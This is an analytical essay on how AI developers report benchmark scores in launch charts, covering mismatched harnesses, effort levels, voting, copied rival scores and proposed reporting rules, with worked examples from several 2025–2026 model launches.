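OpenAI said that it hadn't optimised the extra FrontierCode message for the test and that lifting the ExploitGym time limit had little effect. Astra didn't lead on FrontierCode Main even with the message. The other two rows raise a newer problem. One lists a score for Fable 5.1 that isn't from the model customers get, and the other lists a score that more than one model produced.

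Coding comparisons across companies are even harder. After Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the same week, Marie (2026) noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that their published scores would make Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best coding agent, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. He doubted this because the companies had said so little about their harnesses, prompts and tools. Artificial Analysis ranked the last two in the opposite order, with Fable 5.1 scoring 70 on its coding index and Astra 67, according to TNW. It ran Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

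### Scores that changed after publication

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that several numbers in its table had changed within hours. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's listed FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points with the model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates.

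ARC Prize's table suggests why one of the scores changed. In a draft sent to reporters before the launch, OpenAI gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is its Provider Adapter score at max effort. The published 99.9% is its score at high effort. OpenAI states on its page that scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it probably replaced the max-effort score with the best of the six. Choosing scores this way favors higher results, although here it added only 1.3 points.

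OpenAI also raised Sol's score from 5.5% to 11.5% on a hacking test it had built from 20 recent software vulnerabilities. It told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it might change the number back. The surviving page lists 5.5%, but a footnote gives a different explanation, that the lower figure is an artefact of a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face. With 20 vulnerabilities, the difference is about one more success for Sol. Astra scored 39.0%, well ahead of Sol in both versions.

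Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for the hallucination test didn't give the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI found the changes less surprising, because the model version, harness and grading often keep shifting until the last days before a launch.

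TNW thought the changes mostly favoured Astra. They did for part of launch day, but the surviving version of the page is more balanced. It shows the original hallucination rates and Fable 5.1's original FrontierMath score of 87.8%. It also keeps score increases of 0.2 points for Astra on a coding test and of 1.5 and 1.9 points for two Claude models on HealthBench Professional.

### GPT-6.2 and the choice of effort level

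The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses remained when OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in the autumn. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quoted ARC Prize's results:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, $24,200 | 100.0%, $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9%, $5,500 | 98.2%, $1,500 |
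| Astra's lead | 15.4 points | 1.8 points |

ARC Prize labelled both harnesses, but it gave the Provider Adapter score first and called Astra the first model to reach 100%. Of the two scores, only the Standard score now shows a substantial difference between these models.

Mowshowitz himself complained about effort levels. OpenAI's launch charts plotted scores against cost, and in most of them its models matched Anthropic's best scores at a much lower price. He thought OpenAI chose the charts to give that impression, and he mocked the first one for showing how much Fable 5.2 costs when somebody sets it to max "for no reason". On Artificial Analysis's general index, Fable 5.2 led at max effort, but at xhigh, one level lower, it tied with its rivals at 62. Whether Anthropic was ahead, and how expensive its model looked, therefore depended on the effort level.

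## Can it be fair to compare models under different settings?

Comparing models under different settings can be fair if the claim is about which finished system works better and both sides had a proper chance to prepare. A claim that one model is more capable than another needs stricter conditions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, draw this distinction for agents, which combine a model with a harness. How well a model suits its harness matters when choosing between finished agents, but it is a source of error when ranking the models. On a scale where 1 means a ranking free of noise, the benchmarks they studied scored 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed agents and 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models inside them.

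People who argue over launch charts rely on four different rules: give every model identical settings, show each model at its best, give each the same budget, and test each as customers receive it.

### Identical settings

Under identical settings, a difference in scores can come only from the models or from chance, and other people can repeat the test. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, runs every model with the same code and has no special prompts or retry rules for particular models. It avoids products such as Claude Code because a score would partly reflect the product's engineering, and nobody could reproduce the score after the product was updated.

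However, identical settings aren't always neutral. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on its own model, keeps the one that scores highest and uses it to test a rival model. Both models get the same prompt, but the team chose it because it worked for its own model. Google's CoT@32 has this problem because Google developed it while working on Gemini.

A prompt that nobody tuned can favour one model too. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations. With a standard prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, o3-mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. o3-mini reasons before it answers whatever the prompt, while Claude ran without its reasoning mode. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, o3-mini scored 34.2% and Claude 35.3%. Both models had the same settings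 in each comparison, but o3-mini led by 13 points in the first and the two were nearly tied in the second.

A 5-shot test, which includes five worked examples in the prompt, may put a reasoning model at a disadvantage. *From Medprompt to o1*, a Microsoft study, found that worked examples hindered o1-preview.

The evidence is mixed on how much harnesses affect scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that scores for the same model on the SWE-bench leaderboard typically varied by 15.6 points between harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three recent open-weight models in three harnesses, and for two of the models the only significant difference was 1.7 points. The leaderboard includes older models and submissions from different dates, which may explain some of the disagreement. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model performed robustly across eight harness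 configurations, and attributes this to varied training data. Newer models may therefore depend less on a particular coding harness, although the ARC-AGI-3 results show that the harness can still make a very large difference outside coding.

Adding more tasks won't make a comparison fair if the harness suits one model. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.1. Testers would need to use several harnesses.

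### Each model at its best

People who build products with a model adjust their prompts to it, so they want to know what it can do after that work. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on eight tasks, first with the same prompt for every model and then with instructions optimised for each. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.23, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 unrelated ones and −1 reversed ones. On average, roughly six of the ten possible pairs of models kept their order.

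Those models date from 2024, and the team didn't repeat the optimisation to see how much the results varied. But *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found a similar effect in current models. On chess puzzles, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started behind GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 but overtook both after optimisation.

This rule requires a developer to put equal effort into the rival's model, but the developer has little reason to do so, because every point it adds to the rival's score shrinks its own lead. Even a developer acting in good faith may not know what to adjust. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), a study of recommender systems, points out that experienced users of a method make small adjustments that seem too trivial to write down, and that outsiders can't get proper results without them.

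Older research fields have the same problem. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 73% of the papers it surveyed discussed tuning the proposed model, but 78% gave no information about tuning the models used for comparison. The researchers may have tuned those models well, but readers can't check.

Tuning only one model's prompt can change a ranking. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested this on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the rest on their defaults changed the ranking meaningfully. When the other models got their worst prompts instead, every model could reach first place, including the one that normally came last.

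Microsoft's reply to the Gemini launch shows how much a motivated tester can raise a model's scores. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* says the whole exercise took "just a couple of days". Besides the 90.10% on MMLU, it reports that GPT-4 scored 68.4% on MATH and 87.8% on HumanEval, well ahead of Gemini Ultra on both tests. Google had listed GPT-4 at 52.9% and 67.0%. Some of the increase may come from a newer version of GPT-4, since Microsoft's MMLU chart names the November 2023 version.

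### How much do single runs understate?

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, argue that a score from one model on one run greatly understates what current models can do. They collected ten answers per question from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated two kinds of improvement over the best single model:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average reduction in errors |
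|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | |
| Best model chosen for each question | 88.8% | 54% |
| Best of ten answers from all 21 models | 95.2% | 82% |

The second row assumes a selector that picks in advance the model most likely to answer each question correctly. The third row assumes a judge that checks all 210 answers, always identifies a correct one if there is one, and costs nothing to run. The third row is therefore a form of pass@k with the attempts spread over many models.

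Much of the gain depends on assuming a perfect judge, one that picks the right answer whenever it appears among the samples. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy reached 100% with one answer from each of 21 models. But each question has four options, so 21 random guesses would include the right answer 99.8% of the time. Real selection methods recover much less of the gain. In the Codex experiment, picking samples by their average probability captured only about a sixth of what a perfect judge would.

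In their abstract, Fowler and colleagues also describe the comparison as cost-matched, but this doesn't hold for the 82% figure. The average cost there is $9.34, about 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model. They acknowledge that the judge is idealised and expect that a more efficient method could achieve the gains for less.

Single runs probably understate what a well-built system can achieve. That is a reason to publish scores that use voting or selection across several attempts, but it doesn't justify giving the extra attempts to only some of the models in a chart.

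### Equal cost

A spending budget puts repeated attempts, long reasoning and tool use on a common scale. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that agent evaluations must control for cost, and shows how to compare agents with different prices. Suppose one agent solves 60% of tasks at $1 each and another solves 80% at $3 each. Sending half the tasks to each would solve 70% at an average of $2. A third agent that solves 65% at $2 each is worse than this combination, even though it is more accurate than the cheapest agent.

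The tester still has to choose the budget, and that choice can favour one side. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models token budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than benchmarks usually allow. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test with one small budget can hide much of their improvement. The researchers recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range.

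This requires token counts or costs for both models, and launches often omit them. DeepLearning.AI's article *Grok 3 Scales Up* could only describe the extra computation behind Grok 3 mini's higher scores as "unspecified". Published costs aren't always reliable either. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) found that reported costs for agents differed by up to 11.7 times from standardised estimates based on token counts.

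The harness can change how many tokens a model uses even when it barely affects accuracy. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tests, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three. GLM-5.3 therefore used nearly three times as many tokens per solved task as Kimi K3 in the first harness, but only about 1.4 times as many in the second.

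### Each model as customers receive it

A buyer learns most from a test of the product on sale, with its normal settings and harness. If a company has built better memory or tools around its model, the customer benefits from them, so there's no reason to remove them from the test.

But such a test can't show whether the model or the surrounding software produced the result, which may no longer hold after the next update. The same model can also come with different effort levels and tools, so there may be several products to choose from, or none at launch. McKay noted in *Microsoft Shares New Prompting Techniques* that Microsoft compared GPT-4 with Gemini Ultra, which Google was not expected to release until the following year. Microsoft's method wasn't available to ordinary customers either, because it used confidence scores that OpenAI's public interface didn't yet provide.

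### Who led under each rule?

| Rule | Gemini Ultra v GPT-4, MMLU | Grok 3 v o3-mini-high, AIME 2025 | GPT-5 v Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | GPT-4 at 5-shot, Gemini Ultra at CoT@32 | o3-mini-high with one attempt; undecided with 64 votes | Undecided: tasks, harness and prompts differed |
| Each at its best | Tie on the best published scores | Undecided: no voting score for o3-mini-high | Tie on the published scores |
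| Equal cost | Undecided: no price for Gemini Ultra | Undecided: no token counts for Grok 3 | Undecided: no comparable cost per task |
| As customers receive it | Undecided: Gemini Ultra wasn't on sale | Probably o3-mini-high | Undecided: neither score came from a standard product |

Of the results here, only Gemini Ultra's under CoT@32 supports a company's claim to have taken the lead. Most of the other cells are undecided because a company didn't publish a number or hadn't yet released a model.

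The two ties are also provisional, because the published scores may not show either model at its best. Nobody outside Google could tune Gemini Ultra, and Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 without extended thinking.

xAI's wording helps decide which rule should apply to Grok 3. TechCrunch's *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025) noted that xAI was advertising Grok 3 as the "world's smartest AI". That is a claim about the model, so the natural test is the matched single-attempt scores, on which Grok 3 lost.

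Comparing Grok 3 mini with o3-mini-high at equal cost might have given a closer result. At the prices *MathArena* later recorded, one run of o3-mini-high cost as much as six runs of Grok 3 mini. With a vote among six answers, Grok 3 mini would probably have scored between its single-attempt 82% and its 64-vote 90.8%. o3-mini-high's 86.6% falls within that range, so either model could have scored higher.

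The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an independent test, cannot settle the GPT-5 comparison. It records accuracy and cost for each combination of model and harness, which is the right kind of data, but its version of SWE-bench Verified has only 50 tasks. With so few tasks, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 6 points, far too large to resolve a gap of 0.4 points.

### Three different faults

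Critics of these launches often combine three complaints: that a developer used different settings, that it didn't disclose them, or that it disclosed them where readers of the chart wouldn't look. One of these complaints can be valid when the others aren't.

Google's MMLU comparison has the first and third faults. The main table in *Gemini* lists the settings beneath the MMLU scores, so the accusation that Google hid them is wrong. Jeff Dean's defence of the technical report answers that accusation, but not the complaint that the launch post didn't mention that the settings differed.

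xAI also used different settings. It seems to have been guilty of the second fault until its blog post identified the voting method, two days after the livestream. That leaves the third fault, because the chart still invited readers to compare the tops of the bars. Boris Power's accusation of cheating blurs these points.

GPT-5's launch mainly shows a mild form of the first fault. OpenAI disclosed the missing tasks, so its mistake was claiming a record on such a small lead.

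## Which reporting rules did the disputes expose, and do developers follow them now?

Developers now disclose many of the settings behind their launch scores, but they still compare scores that came from different procedures. The disputes point to five rules for a launch chart:

1. Name the settings beside the score. xAI showed its Grok 3 bars in a livestream and took two days to explain in writing that the upper parts came from 64 votes.
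2. Print a matched pair for every headline comparison. Google had tested both Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 with CoT@32, but its launch chart used that setting only for Gemini Ultra.
3. Give the number of tasks and name any that were left out. OpenAI did both for GPT-5.
4. Mark copied scores. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 on MMLU was four points higher than the one Stanford's testers got, so readers need to know whose measurement they are looking at.
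5. Report cost and sampling error. GPT-5's claimed record on SWE-bench Verified rested on a gap of two tasks.

The second rule would have prevented the most trouble, because readers can't tell from a label such as "5-shot" which model leads when the settings match. Testing both models at the same settings is also often cheap. The estimate for 64 runs of o3-mini-high, for example, was $123.

Sometimes a developer can't produce a matched pair of scores because the rival's model isn't available or only the rival has the results for each task. It can still calculate how much the mismatch could change the score. For example, OpenAI could have reported GPT-5's possible range on all 500 tasks, 71.5% to 76.1%, beside Anthropic's 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. Because the range includes 74.5%, readers would have seen that GPT-5 had not clearly set a record.

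The rules allow a developer to test its own model with different settings from a competitor's, such as a vote over 64 answers or its own harness, as long as readers can also see a comparison that uses the same settings for both models.

### What recent launches disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all followed some of these rules in 2026. The table covers three launches. The GPT-6.2 Astra entries describe single comparisons reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The Grok 4.6 entries come from a copy of xAI's table in a blog post, Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026). A dash means that the source doesn't cover the item.

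| | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Grok 4.6 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort level | best score at any level | xhigh for Astra, max for Claude Fable 5.2 | high for Grok, max for rivals |
| Attempts | one and up to four on SRE-Bench | five on AA-AnalystAgent | not given |
| Harness | own harness on ARC-AGI-3 | – | – |
| Task count | offline subset of OSWorld 2.0 named | 122 for Astra, 113 for Fable 5.2 | – |
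| Source of rival scores | mixed, partly explained in footnotes | benchmark's leaderboard | best self-reported or public score |
| Uncertainty | none in the table | – | none in the copied table |

In its September post, OpenAI disclosed more about its evaluation settings for some benchmarks than for others. It used the official settings for Claude on OSWorld 2.0, but the Claude scores it listed for BenchCAD reflect three modifications described in Anthropic's documentation. Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%, but OpenAI did not state in the footnote whether Astra was tested with the same modifications.

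OpenAI's rule of reporting the best score at any effort level also tends to inflate scores by chance. Suppose a model does equally well at all six levels, but each score varies by about 2 points from run to run. The best of the six scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A rival's score from a single level doesn't have this upward bias. OpenAI could avoid the problem by choosing the level in advance or by reporting a new run at the winning level.

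### The GPT-6.2 comparison

OpenAI's announcement of 17 November 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promised better results with fewer output tokens. One widely reported comparison used Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost.

The models were scored on different sets of tasks because the benchmark's leaderboard had excluded nine on which Fable 5.2 had used a fallback model. OpenAI noted the exclusion, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), so readers can check whether it affected the comparison.

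If Fable 5.2 scored s on 113 tasks, full credit on the other nine would raise its score by

(9/122) × (1 − s).

To close the 5.5-point gap with full credit on the missing tasks, Fable 5.2 would need to have scored below about 25% on the tasks that did count. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% in September and put the new Astra 5.2 points higher. If the old score hadn't changed, the new Astra is at 64.5%, so Fable 5.2 probably scored close to 59%. Full credit on the missing tasks would then raise it to 62.0%, still 2.5 points behind, so the omission can't reverse Astra's lead.

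A bigger worry is that the 5.5-point lead could be due to chance. If every task were simply passed or failed, the gap between two separately tested models would have a standard error of about 6 points, or about 4.5 if their results had a correlation of 0.5. Agents' Last Exam gives partial credit in this comparison, which makes the error smaller, but calculating how much smaller would require the scores for each task.

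The cost claim depends on the effort level. OpenAI compared Astra at xhigh with Fable 5.2 at max, Fable's most expensive setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average cost of $26.54 per task on the company's general index. Astra cost $4.00 per task on the same index at its own highest setting, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). That is 15% of Fable 5.2's cost. This suggests that buyers shouldn't expect the same saving everywhere, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's 5% figure, because the index has different tasks.

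The saving over the old Astra also varied by benchmark. OpenAI reported a cost less than a third of the old Astra's on Agents' Last Exam, while the average cost on the Artificial Analysis index fell by about a third, from $6.24 to $4.00.

OpenAI's comparison of its own two new models on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, was fairer because both were at max effort. The smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI had less reason to make either model look bad, as was also true of the o1 and o3-mini charts.

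A chart should give the rule for counting attempts as well as their number, as another GPT-6.2 score shows. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Pass@5 would require only one correct answer in five. A model with a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt would get all five right only 59% of the time.

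The score also implies that Astra's pass@1 was between 62.5% and about 91%. It would be 62.5% if Astra always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, and about 91% if it had the same chance on every question, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. A reader who compared Astra's 62.5% with a rival's pass@1 could therefore understate Astra's performance by up to 28 points.

### Scores for the same model in rival tables

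Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight days before GPT-6.2 came out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists a score of 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific research tasks. OpenAI's September table listed 64.6% for the same model on the same version. The difference might come from a new run, another harness or a repair to some of the tasks. Both sources list 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, so that score may have been copied from OpenAI's table.

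OpenAI's September score for GPT-6 Astra was 3.5 points lower than the article's, which made the next launch confusing. OpenAI claimed a new high for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine points above GPT-6 Astra. The article had given 74.6% for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards. Adding nine points to OpenAI's September score gives 73.6%, which is below Mythos 5.2, but adding nine to the article's score gives 77.1%, which is above it. OpenAI may also have adopted the higher score, or it may not have counted Mythos, which isn't open to all customers. Readers told only that Astra gained nine points can't tell which model leads.

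Anthropic followed the second rule in at least one comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 beat other frontier models "run on the same harness" on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. The harness may suit Claude better, but a small difference in prompts is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

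xAI used a different approach for Grok 4.6 in August. (It has since released Grok 4.7.) Its footnote read: "Third-party model scores are the best of self-reported or publicly available results." Taking the best available score favours the rivals, whereas in the Grok 3 chart xAI gave only its own models the extra attempts. In seven of the ten rows, a rival had the highest score, and xAI printed it in bold.

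That makes Grok 4.6's three wins more believable, but it doesn't mean the models were tested under the same settings. The best rival score in one row may come from a different harness than the best rival score in the next. Scores for the same model can also differ between sources. xAI's table lists 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 on FrontierCode 1.1 Extended, while OpenAI's table, published three weeks later, lists 64.9%. The two companies' figures for DeepSWE, another programming test, match after rounding.

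Onyx Digital Intelligence points out that xAI ran Grok at high effort but listed its rivals at max, and left out the details on repeated trials that Anthropic normally gives. Anthropic's figures typically average five trials. Grok also led Fable 5 by only 12 points on GDPVal-AA, which uses chess-style ratings. With that lead, Grok would be expected to win about 52% of direct comparisons.

The blog post gives another example of why a chart should identify the exact task set. Grok 4.6 scored 26% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 in xAI's table and 88.4% on version 2.1 in a test by Artificial Analysis. Both scores may be right because they come from different versions of the benchmark.

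Better disclosure in the table didn't stop people from overstating the result. Elon Musk called Grok 4.6 "objectively #1" on a combination of intelligence, speed and cost, without saying how he weighted them. Another X user then said Grok had crushed GPT-5.6 Sol, citing one of the three benchmarks Grok won. Reporting rules can still give critics the numbers to check such claims.

Meta and Google were also among the companies that Marie criticised for saying too little about their coding harnesses.

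### How open-weight developers report rival scores

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish a technical report alongside the launch post. Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 of these reports in *The novelty exposed*. In eight, the developers reran every model they compared with their own under one setup, and in 22 they copied some or all of the rival scores. Eight reports included a test by an outside party.

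The sample came from the Transformers library, a collection of model code maintained by the company Hugging Face. The documentation for 91 of the library's 171 language-model architectures linked to a paper. There were 82 different papers, of which 64 met the study's conditions, such as naming the model and dating from 2020 or later. Türkoğlu randomly selected 40 of the 64, drawing from each period in proportion to its number of papers.

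Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every report separately and supported each answer with a quotation. A program checked that the quotations appeared in the reports, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. No person has checked the results yet. The two readers agreed fairly well on whether developers had rerun the tests on rival models (kappa 0.77) and whether they had copied scores (kappa 0.73). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. However, both models could have made the same mistake, and the program could not check whether they had interpreted the quotations correctly.

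Türkoğlu's results for individual reports add some detail:

| Did the report rerun the rival models? | Reports |
|---|---|
| All of them | 8 |
| Some of them | 20 |
| None of them | 2 |
| Not stated | 10 |

Mixing the two sources was therefore the most common practice. The fourth rule matters most here, because a reader might assume that all the scores in one table came from one test.

Four of the ten reports sampled from 2025 reran everything, compared with four of the 28 from earlier years. This may be a sign of improvement, but the numbers are too small to be sure, and neither of the two reports from 2026 reran everything.

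The 2023 Mistral 7B report was the only one of the 40 that both retested all the rival models and included an outside evaluation. Mistral used its own testing software on every model.

Türkoğlu proposes seven reporting rules, two of which are very similar to the ones above. A developer should rerun its rivals' models under one setup and mark any score it copies. It should also report more than one run or state that there was only one, and stating this takes almost no effort. Only four of the 40 reports mentioned repeated training runs or gave a spread across runs, and none of the 26 from 2024 or later did. Because this count concerns training runs, it doesn't show how often developers repeated their benchmark runs.

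We can't infer from these results how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google report their closed models, because the library contains only models whose code is public and so excludes GPT-6, Claude and Gemini. The study also covers technical reports, while most of the disputes concerned launch posts and charts. Developers of closed models could report their evaluations better or worse than the developers studied. Closed models are harder to check, because outside testing depends on the seller's access rules and prices, while anyone with enough hardware can rerun an open model. But a large company can afford more testing than a small open-weight team.

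Even among open models, the sample probably leaves out the worst cases. The 80 architectures with no linked paper could not be selected, and Türkoğlu describes them as the least documented.

### What Evaluation Cards would add

A common format would make it easier to see whether two scores are comparable. Reuel, Chim and colleagues built one in *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026). It combines information about the benchmark, the model and how the test was run in a single record. The team derived the format from 52 papers on evaluation practice and from interviews with engineers, evaluators and policy staff.

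Each score gets a five-level address: the family of related benchmarks, any composite index it belongs to, the benchmark itself, the part of the benchmark, and the scoring rule. The team's example is the claim that GPT-5 achieved 0.994 on MATH. In the record, this score is the accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a shorter version of the benchmark, as used by Artificial Analysis. Someone comparing it with a score on the full benchmark would see the mismatch. The address would also distinguish a SWE-bench Verified score from a SWE-bench Pro score.

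The cards then show four kinds of information about a score:

- whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt, token limit and reasoning mode
- how much of the rest of the record is filled in
- whether the developer or somebody else produced the score
- whether the setup or the results differ between sources

The last of these is the most relevant to launch charts. For Google's MMLU comparison, a complete card would show that the prompt and the selection rule differed. Google could still publish the comparison, and the card wouldn't show what GPT-4 would have scored with CoT@32, so the card supports the first rule much better than the second.

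Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside tester gave the full settings in 16.6% of cases and the developer in none.

Some of these gaps may reflect how the team collected the data. The cards draw on existing databases, which may omit settings that developers mentioned in footnotes, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the developer kept the setting secret. Still, a reader who has to search footnotes for a setting faces much the same problem as with the Gemini and GPT-6 Astra launches.

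For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so most published scores can't be checked against a second result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Organisations don't choose at random which models to retest, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many scores are wrong. But it is consistent with the cases of GPT-4 on MMLU and GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench Verified, where outsiders got much lower scores than the developer.

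Developers haven't necessarily adopted the format, despite the large number of results. Thirty organisations contributed the underlying data, and Reuel and colleagues fill in most of each card automatically because earlier documentation schemes that asked people to complete forms never became widely used. They also list narrower standards, such as STREAM, which covers reports on chemical and biological tests.

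Automatic collection can cover many models without anyone's permission, but it can't recover information that a developer never published, such as o3-mini-high's consensus@64 score. The same limit applies to Miller's advice to compare models question by question, which requires the results for each question. A developer could publish those results for its own model without revealing the prompts or answers.

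### Can independent testers replace launch charts?

Independent testers solve part of the problem by running rival models themselves and publishing the settings. Artificial Analysis labels its entry for Fable 5.2 "Max, Default Fallback", so readers can see the effort level and what happened when the model declined a task. The entry lists a score of 65 on the general index, 44 minutes and $26.54 per task, and 275 million output tokens in total, nearly four times the median for comparable models. A launch chart with this much detail would satisfy most of the first rule and half of the fifth.

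The fallback label matters because testers can treat a refused task in several ways, and the choice can change a ranking when scores are close. The leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam left such tasks out, while Artificial Analysis counted the fallback model's answers. Counting those answers is closer to measuring what a customer would get, while leaving the tasks out is closer to testing Fable 5.2 itself. A strict tester could also give no credit for a refusal.

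Independent scores also go out of date when the tester changes the test. On version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 57, an improvement of about 5 points. OpenAI's September table listed GPT-6 Astra at 61.2, but that score came from version 4.1.1. Comparing it with the newer model's 62 would suggest an improvement of less than one point.

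Testers can disagree about which model is best even when each treats all models the same. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first, three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They work at the research firm SemiAnalysis, which built GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields where it expects advanced models to matter most, including chip design, law and finance.

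They criticise Agents' Last Exam for choosing its fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Neither choice is neutral, and a buyer would do better to look at the score for their own field, although scores for single fields are less certain. If the 206 tasks were spread evenly, each field would have about 19, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 points. Kan and colleagues conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra is bad at software engineering, but that would be hard to establish from so few tasks unless the gap was very large.

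Epoch AI's results raise a different question, whether a high position on a public benchmark means much for real work. A launch chart wouldn't show a buyer this, even if its settings were perfectly matched. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's general capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

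Access is a more serious limit on independent testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that organisations have to apply to use Mythos. An outside tester with only a normal account can check Fable's scores but not Mythos's, such as its 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science. OpenAI likewise ran some of its GPT-6 Astra tests in a research environment that may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT.

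Testers who want results ready on launch day also depend on the developer for early access. OpenAI's September post included praise for Astra from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI. There's no sign that this influenced their results, and ARC Prize published Astra's less flattering score of 62.7% on the same day. But a developer can choose which outside quotations and scores to include in its announcement, and it has a reason to give early access to testers it trusts.

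An independent tester still has to choose a harness. Astra's scores on ARC Prize's two harnesses differed by 36 points at max effort, and neither score is a mistake. ARC Prize published both, with the costs, which was more useful than picking one. Epoch AI did something similar when it left 16 tasks out of SWE-bench Verified and checked how much this affected the results.

Repeated tests are expensive too. Five runs of GPT-6 Astra at max effort with the Standard harness would have cost about $130,000, based on the price of ARC Prize's single run. A developer can afford this more easily than a nonprofit can, and it has the model before anyone else does.
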